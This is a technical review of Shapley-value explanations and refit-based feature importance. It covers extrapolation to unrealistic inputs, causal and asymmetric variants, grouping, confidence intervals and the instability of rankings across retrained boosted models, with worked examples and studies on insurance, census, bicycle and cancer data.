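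This test favours the method because the defence used the same region as the deception. An auditor would have to estimate that region without knowing where the model changes its behaviour. In all these tests, the marginal explanation of the unaltered model also served as the correct answer, so conditional values were bound to look wrong, as in the earlier experiments by Janzing and colleagues. Two of the three authors had also worked on those experiments.

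### Weighting outputs by density

Yeh and colleagues had proposed another solution in 2022, called joint baseline Shapley values. It multiplies the model's output by the density $p$ of the hybrid, so that unlikely inputs count for little:

$$v(S) = f(x^*_S, x'_{\text{rest}})\,p(x^*_S, x'_{\text{rest}})$$

Here $x'$ is a reference input. A second version averages over many reference inputs.

Taufiq and colleagues object that the shares then explain the product of $f$ and $p$ rather than the model. Their counterexample has two independent standard normal features and the model $f(x) = \exp(x_1^2/2)$. The density is proportional to $\exp(-x_1^2/2 - x_2^2/2)$, so $x_1$ cancels and the product is proportional to $\exp(-x_2^2/2)$. All the credit therefore goes to $x_2$, even though the model depends only on $x_1$.

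The objection is decisive if the goal is to explain a prediction. Even adding 100 to every prediction would change the shares, because each coalition's value would rise by 100 times the density. ManifoldShap avoids this problem because it uses the density only to decide whether a hybrid counts.

### Comparing like with like

Rozenfeld's *stratified* method avoids some unrealistic inputs. It divides the data by the value of one feature and computes marginal Shapley values within each part, or stratum. For example, to explain a prediction for a 20-year-old, the software takes values for the missing features only from background rows for other 20-year-olds.

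Within a stratum, the chosen feature never changes, so it gets no share. Its influence instead shifts the baseline (the average prediction that the explanation starts from), which now differs between strata. To restore a common baseline, the user has to assign the difference to some feature, and Rozenfeld bases this choice on causal knowledge.

In the spline example, $X_2$ only records the sign of $X_1$, and the prediction for the instance $(-1, 0)$ is −1. The average prediction in the negative stratum is −0.80, so $X_1$ gets −0.20 within it. The difference between that stratum's average and the overall average of 0.80 is −1.60. If $X_2$ determines the sign of $X_1$, $X_2$ gets this −1.60. If $X_1$ determines $X_2$, $X_1$ gets the full −1.80 and $X_2$ gets zero.

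Each answer is the same whether the model extrapolates linearly or as a constant, because the software never creates an impossible input. The two answers average to the conditional shares of −1.00 and −0.80. We can't tell from the data which answer is right, so the method depends on the causal assumption.

### The motor insurance study

Rozenfeld also tried the method on French motor insurance data with about 680,000 policies. A gradient-boosted tree model predicted the logarithm of how often a driver makes a claim. Two of its features, the driver's age and the bonus-malus score, were strongly related. The score starts at 100, and lower values indicate a better record. Most drivers over 35 have scores near 50, while drivers aged 18 to 23 tend to have scores near 100. Marginal sampling would often give a young driver a score near 50, a combination that is rare in the data.

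The study explained 50 test cases for each age from 18 to 80, 3,150 in total, using training rows of the same age as background. The stratified and ordinary marginal shares were nearly equal for most features, but they differed considerably for the bonus-malus score, where the stratified shares were higher for older drivers and lower for younger ones. After the differences between the age groups' baselines were attributed to age, the stratified method didn't show the negative share that the ordinary method gave age for drivers between 30 and 40.

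These differences don't prove that extrapolation distorted the ordinary values, because the two methods compare each driver with different groups of people. A score of 80 is good for a 20-year-old and poor for a 50-year-old, so the score's stratified share should differ between the two drivers even if the model never extrapolates badly.

The same point weakens one of the study's conclusions. Older drivers had higher stratified shares than younger drivers with the same score, and Rozenfeld takes this as a sign of a strong interaction between age and score. A model without interactions can also produce this pattern. Suppose each point of the score adds 0.01 to the prediction at every age, and the average score is 95 at age 20 and 55 at age 50. A score of 80 then gets a stratified share of −0.15 at age 20 and 0.25 at age 50. In the ordinary explanations, the share of a score near 50 didn't vary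 with age, which is what such an additive model would give.

Stratifying also requires enough rows in every stratum. The insurance data average thousands of policies per year of age, but dividing by several features would soon leave too few rows per stratum. Within a stratum, the other features can still form unrealistic combinations.

### Adding causes before their effects

Ordinary Shapley values average over every order in which features can join. Frye and colleagues, in their paper on *asymmetric Shapley values*, allow unequal weights $w(\pi)$ on the orders $\pi$:

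$$\phi_i = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(\text{features up to and including } i) - v(\text{features before } i)\bigr]$$

To favour root causes, asymmetric Shapley values use only orders in which each known cause joins before its effects. A cause then gets credit for all the information it carries about its effects, which get credit only for what they add to that information. The user doesn't need a complete causal graph, because features with no known causal relation can join in any order. The resulting values satisfy efficiency, additivity and the dummy property, but not symmetry.

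The order alone doesn't prevent unrealistic inputs. Frye and colleagues avoid them by combining the order with the conditional value function, so they need the same estimates as other conditional methods. For the spline, this combination gives exactly the same shares as the stratified method. Rozenfeld therefore suggests that stratification might compute asymmetric values without estimating conditional distributions, but shows the equivalence only for the spline.

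Frye and colleagues tested asymmetric Shapley values on census data, using a neural network that predicted with 85% accuracy whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They counted only the feature orders that placed four causes (age, sex, native country and race) before the other eight features. Sex then had the largest global Shapley value, about three percentage points of accuracy, but its value was fairly small when all orders counted. Sex helps to predict marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours, and the asymmetric values credit it for that information.

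### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep all the orders but change the value function to

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x^*_S)\bigr]$$

Janzing and colleagues used the same formula to describe setting a program's inputs, where changing one input leaves the others unchanged. Here it describes setting the real features, so changing the season would also change the temperature, but not vice versa.

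This lets us divide a feature's share into a direct and an indirect effect. The *direct* effect is the change in the prediction when the feature takes its known value and the distribution of the missing features stays the same. The *indirect* effect comes from the resulting change in that distribution. Marginal values contain only direct effects.

Suppose a model uses only the second of two features, $f(x) = x_2$. Both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, and the instance to explain is $(1, 1)$. In a *chain*, the first feature causes the second. For example, season affects temperature. With a *confounder*, a third variable causes both features. For example, a genetic predisposition might cause both obesity and sleep apnoea. The table gives the share of $x_1$, then that of $x_2$.

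| Version | Chain | Confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Conditional | 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.45 and 0.55 |
| Asymmetric conditional | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.45 and 0.55 |
| Causal | 0.45 and 0.55 | 0 and 1 |
| Asymmetric causal | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0 and 1 |

Only the two causal versions give $x_1$ credit in the chain and none with the confounder, where changing $x_1$ would not affect $x_2$.

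Heskes and colleagues also show that asymmetric Shapley values can change abruptly when the user adds a causal link, even one with zero strength. Suppose a model returns 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features is 1, and each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1. When the prediction is 1, each feature's share is 0.25. If the user declares that the first feature causes the second with zero strength, the asymmetric shares jump to 0 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second, while the causal shares stay at 0.25.

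Full causal knowledge is rarely available, so their software only requires the user to sort the features into ordered groups and state whether the dependence within each group comes from a confounder or from mutual influence. For data on bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., they placed the long-term trend first, then season, then weather.

Two days in 2012, one in October and one in December, had temperatures of about 13 degrees and similar predicted rentals. The marginal explanations were almost the same for both days and gave most credit to temperature, although 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. The asymmetric explanations emphasised season, and the causal ones divided the credit between season and temperature. Heskes and colleagues find the causal explanations the most natural, but acknowledge that user studies are still needed.

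Causal Shapley values can still depend on extrapolation. To find the value of knowing only the temperature, the software sets it to 30 degrees and lets the season vary, so some of the model's inputs are winter days at 30 degrees. If a confounder explains the correlation between the two features, causal Shapley values treat them exactly as marginal Shapley values do.

In the spline example, suppose $X_1$ causes $X_2$. When only $X_2 = 0$ is known, the causal version still runs the model on positive values of $X_1$, which can't occur with $X_2 = 0$. The regression and the tree that splits on $X_2$ agree on all real data, but the causal shares of $X_1$ and $X_2$ are −1.40 and −0.40 for the regression and −1.20 and −0.60 for the tree. The asymmetric version always adds $X_1$ first, so it never uses the coalition containing only $X_2$ and gives −1.80 and 0 for both models.

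### Genes and causal graphs

van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, applied asymmetric values to 845 patients with colorectal cancer. They wanted to know how much gene activity contributes to predictions of relapse-free survival. Genes can affect the stage of a tumour, so the genes had to join before the stage. The model was a random forest adapted to data that combine many genes with a few clinical features. Its C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that it ranks correctly, was 0.754, where 0.5 is chance.

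| Feature | Contribution to the C-index, all orders | Genes before stage |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| Tumour stage | 0.091 | 0.062 |
| Sex, age and tumour site | 0.033 | 0.019 |

Without any genetic features, the model's C-index was 0.731, only 0.023 lower than with them. A doctor who looked only at that difference might underestimate the genes' importance, because much of their information is also available from the tumour stage.

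The study used conditional Shapley values, which are difficult to estimate with 500 genes, so Van de Wiel and colleagues summarised the genes in ten components that kept about half of their variation. When the genes were missing, the software drew values for these components and then used the full gene profile of the most similar real patient. Each profile was therefore realistic by itself, but it didn't necessarily fit the patient's known features. The researchers warn against interpreting the shares causally without further assumptions.

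In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) assign credit to the arrows of a causal graph instead of its features. Their method, DAG-SHAP, fixes the value passed along one arrow without changing the other arrows. A feature's share is the sum of the shares of its outgoing arrows. They argue that asymmetric Shapley values give a cause no credit for interacting with its effects, because the cause always joins before them. They also argue that causal Shapley values credit an effect for influence it inherited from its cause.

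In one example, $X_1$ is between 0 and 1, $X_2$ is $X_1$ plus another number between 0 and 1, and the output is the larger of $X_1$ and $X_2$. For the instance $(1, 2)$ and a baseline of 0, causal values give 0.75 for $X_1$ and 1.25 for $X_2$, while DAG-SHAP gives 1.5 and 0.5. But asymmetric causal values also give 1.5 and 0.5, so the example doesn't show that DAG-SHAP has an advantage over them.

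The table shows the mean absolute error for neural networks on one simulated and two real datasets.

| Method | Simulated | Census | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-SHAP | 6.84 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Marginal | 19.80 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Conditional | 31.02 | 0.61 | 2.44 |
| Causal | 58.75 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Asymmetric | 78.92 | 0.63 | 1.76 |

Sun and colleagues obtained the reference values by splitting each cause into copies, one per arrow, and explaining the enlarged graph. This builds their definition into the benchmark, so DAG-SHAP's low errors show that it computes what they intended, not that its explanations are better.

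DAG-SHAP does not prevent extrapolation either. When it fixes only the arrow from $X_1$ to $X_2$, the model receives an $X_2$ that fits the explained instance and an unrelated value of $X_1$. In the example, $X_2$ never exceeds $X_1$ by more than 1 in real data, but these inputs can include $(X_1, X_2) = (0.2, 1.7)$.

### Grouping related features

A simpler remedy is to treat dependent features as a single player. If height and weight are one player, the software takes both from the explained instance or both from the same background row, so it never combines one person's height with another's weight. If the groups are independent, every combined input is realistic, and the marginal and conditional Shapley values agree.

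The group's share is generally not the sum of its members' separate shares. Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün (2021) show why this matters for categorical features in *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations*. Software often splits such a feature into several 0/1 columns, and if the columns join separately, a hybrid input can describe someone who is both married and divorced. Adding up the columns' shares afterwards doesn't undo the effect of such inputs, and the shares of features outside the group can still be wrong.

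Amoukou and colleagues compared the two calculations on census data, using a random forest with four categorical features. The ranking of the features changed for 10% of 5,000 people. The exact figure is uncertain because both calculations used path-dependent TreeSHAP, which they found inaccurate in another test.

Grouping hides how credit divides within the group. In the earlier example with the model $10(x_1 - x_2)$, the marginal shares were 10 and −10.1, while the two features grouped as a single player would get −0.1. The combined share describes the prediction better, but it doesn't show that the model responds strongly to any difference between the two features. Likewise, a doctor can't learn from the gene study which of the 500 genes mattered. In a fairness audit, grouping sex with occupation would hide whether the model used sex.

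The groups also have to contain most of the dependence between features. If nearly every feature is related to every other, the only safe group is the whole set, and its share is the prediction minus the average prediction.

### Checking an explanation

Someone who already has marginal Shapley values can check how much they depend on unsupported inputs, most directly by saving the hybrids and measuring how far they lie from the data. One way is to use the region estimates of Taufiq and colleagues, setting a density threshold that 99% of held-out real rows pass and counting the hybrids that fail it. The Mahalanobis distance is easier to compute but misses nonlinear relationships such as $X_3 = X_1X_2$, which a classifier trained to separate real rows from altered ones can detect.

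A high failure rate doesn't prove the explanation is wrong, because a linear model can extrapolate correctly. It also helps to look at the predictions for the failing hybrids. Impossible predictions, like the negative house values in the Boston data, show that the model extrapolates badly.

A second check is to compute the values in two ways and plot them against each other. In the insurance study, Rozenfeld plotted ordinary marginal shares against stratified ones. Features near the diagonal had similar shares under both methods, but the bonus-malus score was far from it. The same plot works for marginal and conditional values. A large gap between them shows that feature dependence matters but not which version is misleading, since the two also differ for the harmless linear model $f(x) = x_1$.

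The third check is to train several models that predict about equally well and compare their marginal shares for the same cases. Rozenfeld notes that trees with similar accuracy can split on a redundant feature early, late or never, which changes that feature's share. If the marginal shares vary widely while the models' predictions for real rows agree, the data don't determine the explanation.

Agreement between models is more reassuring when they differ in type. Retrained models of the same type may repeat the same error, as most of the random forests did in the two-feature experiment.

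## Measuring importance by refitting the model

Someone who wants to learn about the data, not just audit one model, can avoid hybrid inputs by training another model. Hooker and colleagues recommend removing a feature's information, refitting the model, and measuring how much worse the predictions become. This takes more computing time and gives low scores to features that can substitute for one another.

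### Four ways to remove a feature

Let $L$ be the loss and $f$ the original model. Each measure is the new loss minus the original loss, added up over the rows.

| Measure | Contribution of row $i$ |
|---|---|
| Conditional replacement | $L(y_i, f(x_i^{c,j})) - L(y_i, f(x_i))$ |
| Dropping and refitting | $L(y_i, f^{-j}(x_i)) - L(y_i, f(x_i))$ |
| Permuting and refitting | $L(y_i, f^{\pi,j}(x_i)) - L(y_i, f(x_i))$ |
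| Conditioning and refitting | $L(y_i, f^{c,j}(x_i)) - L(y_i, f(x_i))$ |

Here $x_i^{c,j}$ is row $i$ with a new value of feature $j$, drawn from its distribution given the row's other features. The model $f^{-j}$ is trained without feature $j$, $f^{\pi,j}$ on data with that column shuffled, and $f^{c,j}$ on data with that column drawn conditionally. The three refitting formulas in the 2021 paper have the two losses in the opposite order, which would give useful features negative scores, so the table swaps them.

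Conditional replacement is the only one of the four methods that keeps the original model, but it needs an estimate of how feature $j$ depends on the others, so it has the same difficulties as conditional Shapley values. Dropping a feature needs no such estimate. Permuting the feature before refitting keeps the number of columns the same, which makes the comparison between the two models fairer. The shuffled rows still include impossible combinations, but the new model has trained on them, so it doesn't have to extrapolate. Conditioning and refitting needs both a conditional distribution and a new model. Hooker and colleagues consider it essentially the gold standard.

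### Why correlated features can both look unimportant

Theorem 2 in the 2021 paper states that all four measures have the same target if the loss is squared error and $f$ is the true expected response:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(f(X) - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_{-j}]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

$X_{-j}$ stands for all features except $j$. The target is the part of the response's variation that the other features cannot predict. Conditional replacement gives twice this value because it compares two independent draws from the same distribution, while a refitted model predicts the average of that distribution. The factor of 2 doesn't affect the ranking of features.

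For a linear model whose features depend on one another linearly, the importance of feature $j$ is proportional to

$$\hat\beta_j^2 \sum_{i=1}^{N} \delta_{ij}^2$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is the error made when the other features predict feature $j$ in row $i$. This is Theorem 3 in the 2021 paper and Theorem 2 in the earlier version by Hooker and Mentch. Permutation importance multiplies the squared coefficient by the feature's whole variance, whereas refitting counts only the variance that the other features leave unexplained.

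With two standardised features and a correlation of 0.9, that share is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Suppose the true response is $x_1 + x_2$ plus noise. Dropping either feature raises the mean squared error by only 0.19, because the refitted model recovers most of its contribution from the other. Dropping both raises the error by 3.8, so an analyst who removed both because each had a low score would increase the error by 20 times as much as either score suggested.

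Hooker and colleagues call this the compensation effect. Dividing each score by the unexplained variance can correct for it, but the correction is exact only for linear models. The most reliable check they know of is to remove or permute pairs of features together and refit the model, because joint importance can't be determined from single-feature scores.

On ten datasets of 200 rows from the ten-feature simulation, all four measures gave the same ranking, apart from simulation error, for random forests, neural networks and linear models. With permutation importance, the ranking had depended on the type of model. The scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ fell when the two features were correlated, as the theorem predicts, so the ranking did not match the order of the coefficients.

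The simulation was also favourable to conditional replacement, because the researchers could calculate the conditional distribution exactly.

### Bicycle rentals

On real data, the choice of measure can change which features an analyst keeps. Hooker and colleagues trained a random forest to predict the logarithm of hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. They ranked the features both by the forest's default out-of-bag permutation importance and by permuting each feature and refitting the forest. Many ranks were similar, but temperature looked important under the first measure and quite unimportant under the second. An analyst using the default scores to screen features might have kept temperature and discarded the year.

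The true importance is unknown here, so the comparison doesn't show that the default score was wrong. The public dataset also records a "feels-like" temperature, which could replace the measured one almost perfectly. If the forest had both, a low score after refitting means only that one of them is enough, not that weather doesn't matter to cyclists.

### Data with a weak signal

A drop in accuracy after refitting doesn't always mean the removed feature carried information. Hooker and colleagues showed this by adding noise features to ten normally distributed ones. Each noise feature had a correlation of 0.7 with one of the originals but added no information about the response once the originals were known. The added features should therefore appear important in a significance test at the 5% level in only about 5% of trials.

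In each setting, 100 trials compared bagged trees and random forests trained on the real columns with models trained on substitutes. When the substitutes were shuffled columns, the test rejected far too often in many settings, especially with many noise features. Shuffling breaks the features' links with one another as well as with the response, and losing the links between features can by itself change how well a forest predicts. Draws from the true conditional distribution kept the rejection rate close to 5%, as did *knockoffs*, artificial columns built to preserve the correlations.

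Mentch and Zhou showed in 2020 that adding a shuffled feature can improve predictions when the signal is weak. This problem also affects measures that drop features, and it is the main reason to prefer conditioning and refitting for formal tests. The simpler measures may be enough for ranking features in data with a strong signal.

### Shapley values over refitted models

Refitting can also supply the value function of a Shapley calculation. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, define the value of a set of features as the reduction in prediction error that it makes possible:

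$$v(S) = \text{error of the best constant} - \text{error of the best model using only } S$$

The resulting *global Shapley importance* describes how useful a feature is across the population, not how it affected one prediction. Dropping a feature and refitting measures only what it contributes when added after all the others, while training a model on that feature alone measures only what it contributes when added first. Shapley importance averages the contribution over every order in which the features can be added, so it divides credit for shared information between the features that carry it.

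The table shows the values for two responses when $x_1$ and $x_2$ have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9.

| Measure | Response $x_1 + x_2$: each feature | Response $x_1$: $x_1$ | Response $x_1$: $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature alone | 3.61 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Dropping and refitting | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Shapley importance | 1.90 | 0.595 | 0.405 |

For the first response, the two Shapley values add up to 3.8, the whole explained variance, whereas the drop-and-refit scores add up to 0.38. For the second response, $x_2$ gets a Shapley value of 0.405 because it helps to predict the response, although it has no effect of its own. Adding an exact copy of a feature would change these Shapley values in the same way as it changes conditional Shapley values.

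How well a feature predicts alone can be a poor guide to its importance, and so can how much it adds after all the others. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen give an example in which the response is the product $ZW$ of two independent standard normal features, plus noise, and a third feature $Q$ is correlated with $Z$. No feature predicts the response by itself, so all three first-step scores are zero. If the correlation is 0.9, dropping each feature in turn and refitting gives scores of 0.19 for $Z$, 1 for $W$ and 0 for $Q$. The Shapley values are 0.23, 0.635 and 0.135, respectively.

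With $d$ features, the full calculation requires $2^d$ models, which came to 1,024 forests in the drug-use study. SAGE takes less computation because it keeps one trained model and averages its output over the missing features. If those averages are conditional on the features that are present and the model is perfect, SAGE estimates the same quantity as refitting.

### Confidence intervals for conditional importance

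Gnasso provides confidence intervals for the conditional version of SAGE. The method splits the data into parts, estimates the dependence between features on some parts, and calculates importance on the rest. It also uses two separate sets of random draws for each coalition, because squaring an average from a single set would make the error too large.

The simulations used 500 rows of data and a fixed linear model with five normally distributed features, whose coefficients were 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0. A 95% interval should contain the true importance in 95% of repetitions. With independent features, it did so in 91% to 96% of 100 repetitions, depending on the feature. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, coverage over 60 repetitions fell to 73% for the first and 68% for the second, while coverage for the independent features was largely unaffected. At a correlation of 0.6, the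 second feature's coverage was already 78%.

With more data, the estimate approaches the truth, but the calculated standard error remains too small for features that nearly duplicate each other. For correlations of about 0.9 or more, Gnasso recommends treating the correlated features as a group or calculating the standard error by resampling. Modeling the dependence incorrectly also lowers coverage. It was 80% and 88% for the two related features when their true relationship was stronger among low values than the method's Gaussian copula allowed.

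A feature can be significant even if the model doesn't use it. In another simulation, the model was $2x_1 + x_3$, and the unused $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$. The conditional method, under which $x_2$ has a true importance of 1.28, found it significant in all 60 repetitions. A marginal version, under which its true importance is zero, found it significant in 5%. The conditional method also found all eight features significant for a boosted model of California house values, but this doesn't show that the model uses all eight.

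### Importance from tabular foundation models

Refitting is simpler with a tabular foundation model, since leaving out a feature means deleting its column from the input table. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tested whether two such models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, recover known importance values as accurately as three boosted-tree libraries (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) and an elastic net do.

The researchers simulated 48 settings, repeating each 50 times. The settings combined 200 or 1,000 training rows, 10 or 50 features, correlations of 0, 0.5 or 0.9 within pairs of features, and four kinds of response: linear, threshold, nonlinear and pure interaction. Some features were redundant, some were correlated substitutes with no effect of their own, and others were pure noise. The researchers calculated the true importance values from the formulas that generated the data.

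The table gives averages for three of the tests. The F1 score is the proportion of the important features that a method finds when it may pick exactly as many features as there are important ones.

| Test | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature alone, nonlinear response: F1 | 0.942 | 0.912 | 0.774–0.845 |
| Dropping and refitting, interactions: error in relative size (lower is better) | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.044–0.058 |
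| SAGE, nonlinear response: rank correlation | 0.803 | 0.812 | 0.788–0.816 |

The foundation models did best when each refitted model had only one feature. Part of this advantage may come from the test procedure, because the boosted trees kept settings tuned for the full set of features and could overfit a single feature. For Shapley importance, which the study tested only with ten features, the two kinds of model performed about equally well.

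Strong correlation could also reverse the result. In the interaction setting with 1,000 rows, 50 features and a correlation of 0.9, dropping and refitting averaged an F1 score of 0.75 with the boosted trees, compared with 0.67 with TabPFN-3 and 0.57 with TabICLv2. The study supports using foundation models to measure importance by refitting. It doesn't show that marginal Shapley values computed from such models are reliable, because it never ran the models on hybrid inputs.

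### How boosted trees settle on one of several similar features

A separate problem can appear when the same type of model is trained again on all the features. The new model can predict equally well but reverse the ranking of correlated features. This can happen without extrapolation, and each explanation can be correct for its own model.

*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) traces part of the problem to each boosted tree being trained on the errors of earlier trees. Suppose two features are almost identical and equally useful. The first tree has to split on one of them, and a tiny numerical difference decides which. That split removes part of the signal the two features share, and what remains fits the chosen feature slightly better than the other. Later trees therefore tend to split on it again, which raises its Shapley values and lowers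 the other feature's.

They tested this with a group of five equally important features with correlations of 0.9. In a single boosted model, the top feature's share of the group's importance rose steadily as the number of trees increased. When they divided the same number of trees among independent models and averaged the explanations, the share stayed flat. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because only the dependence between the trees differed.

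A larger model can therefore make explanations less reproducible. On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, a single model with about 15,000 trees scored 0.938 for stability between repeated runs, where 1 means perfect agreement. The usual approach, tuning and explaining one model, scored 0.958, and averages over independently trained models scored about 0.977. These differences are small, but they were much larger on a breast cancer dataset in which radius, perimeter and area all describe tumour size. There, the single tuned model scored 0.376 and the best average scored 0.925.

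### Faithful, stable and complete rankings

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of features can have all three of the following properties when equally good models disagree about the order of two features:

- Faithful: the ranking follows the importance values of the model it describes.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every retrained model.
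- Complete: the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, say A above B. A stable ranking keeps that order for every model. But at least one model gives B the higher importance, so the ranking is unfaithful to that model. Caraker and colleagues verified this proof in Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments.

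How much the theorem matters in practice depends on how often its assumption holds. If two features play exactly the same role in the data and the training procedure treats them alike, a retrained model is equally likely to rank either one higher, so two retrained models disagree about their order half the time. The paper's summary extends this to all collinear features, but its results show that correlation makes reversals possible and that they become frequent when the features also have similar importance. In the breast cancer data, perimeter and area (both measured at their worst values) had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order differed between 48% of pairs of models. Mean area and the mean number of concave points had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and their order differed in only 2% of pairs.

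A formula in the paper also overstates how much boosting favours the first feature. It predicts that trees split on that feature $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as often as on another in its group, or 5.3 times as often when the correlation is 0.9. The measured ratio was 2.0 for trees with one split and 1.3 for trees of depth three. The theorem doesn't rely on this formula.

Changing the explanation method does not solve the problem. In the same data, the order of 91% of feature pairs was unstable under permutation importance, compared with 41% under SHAP. Conditional Shapley values don't avoid the problem either when the features have equal causal effects. Drop-and-refit scores have their own source of variation because each is the difference between the losses of two trained models, which is small for correlated features.

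### The survey of 77 datasets

Unstable rankings appear to be common. Caraker and colleagues found them in 68% of 77 public datasets. They regard this as a lower bound because the survey had only a 32% chance of detecting instability at their threshold of a 10% reversal rate.

However, their experiments may overstate instability, because each retrained model came with a new split into training and test data. Some reversals may therefore reflect the different cases being explained. In the breast cancer data, 162 of 435 feature pairs were unstable, but the number fell to 102 when all the models used the same training and test data. The 68% may be too high for the same reason. It is also a percentage of datasets, so it doesn't mean that 68% of rankings, or of the features within them, are unreliable.

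### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy, DASH, which trains many models independently and averages each feature's mean absolute Shapley value over them. Random differences in which features the models rely on then tend to cancel. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.9, the order within a group of correlated features reversed in 18.7% of comparisons for single models and 3.7% for averages of 25 models. Repeatedly resampling the data used to explain one model didn't help, because the model's arbitrary reliance on one feature over another stayed the same.

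Averaging gives up completeness, because two features with the same role should receive the same average and be reported as tied. In a finite sample, the two averages will almost never be exactly equal, so the analyst needs a rule for declaring a tie. Caraker and colleagues divide the mean difference between the two features by its standard error and report a tie if the result is below 1.96. A tie means that the models don't determine which feature matters more, though both may still be important.

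The number of models depends on how close the features are. To get the order of two features right 95% of the time, the average needs about

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models, where $\Delta$ is the true difference in importance and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference between models. For worst perimeter and worst area, $\Delta/\sigma$ is about 0.15, which gives 120 models. With averages of 25, the order still reversed 29.8% of the time. The paper reports no reversals with averages of 50, but the pool contained only 50 models. If each average used all of them, no reversal was possible, so this result is probably an artefact.

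Most pairs don't need so many models. The paper suggests starting with five and adding more only where the order remains unclear, which it estimates would take about 12 models on average. Training that many is practical for small boosted models but much less so for a large network.

Averaging also doesn't prevent extrapolation. The April paper's version of DASH computes marginal Shapley values for each model, so it still runs every model on hybrid inputs. Averaging should shrink errors that vary randomly between models, but errors that most of the models share will remain, and the average will then be stable but wrong.

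An averaged ranking also describes what a training procedure tends to produce, but a bank uses one particular model when it refuses a loan. For someone examining a model in use, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting that model's own Shapley values next to the average, with a warning about the features whose order is unstable.
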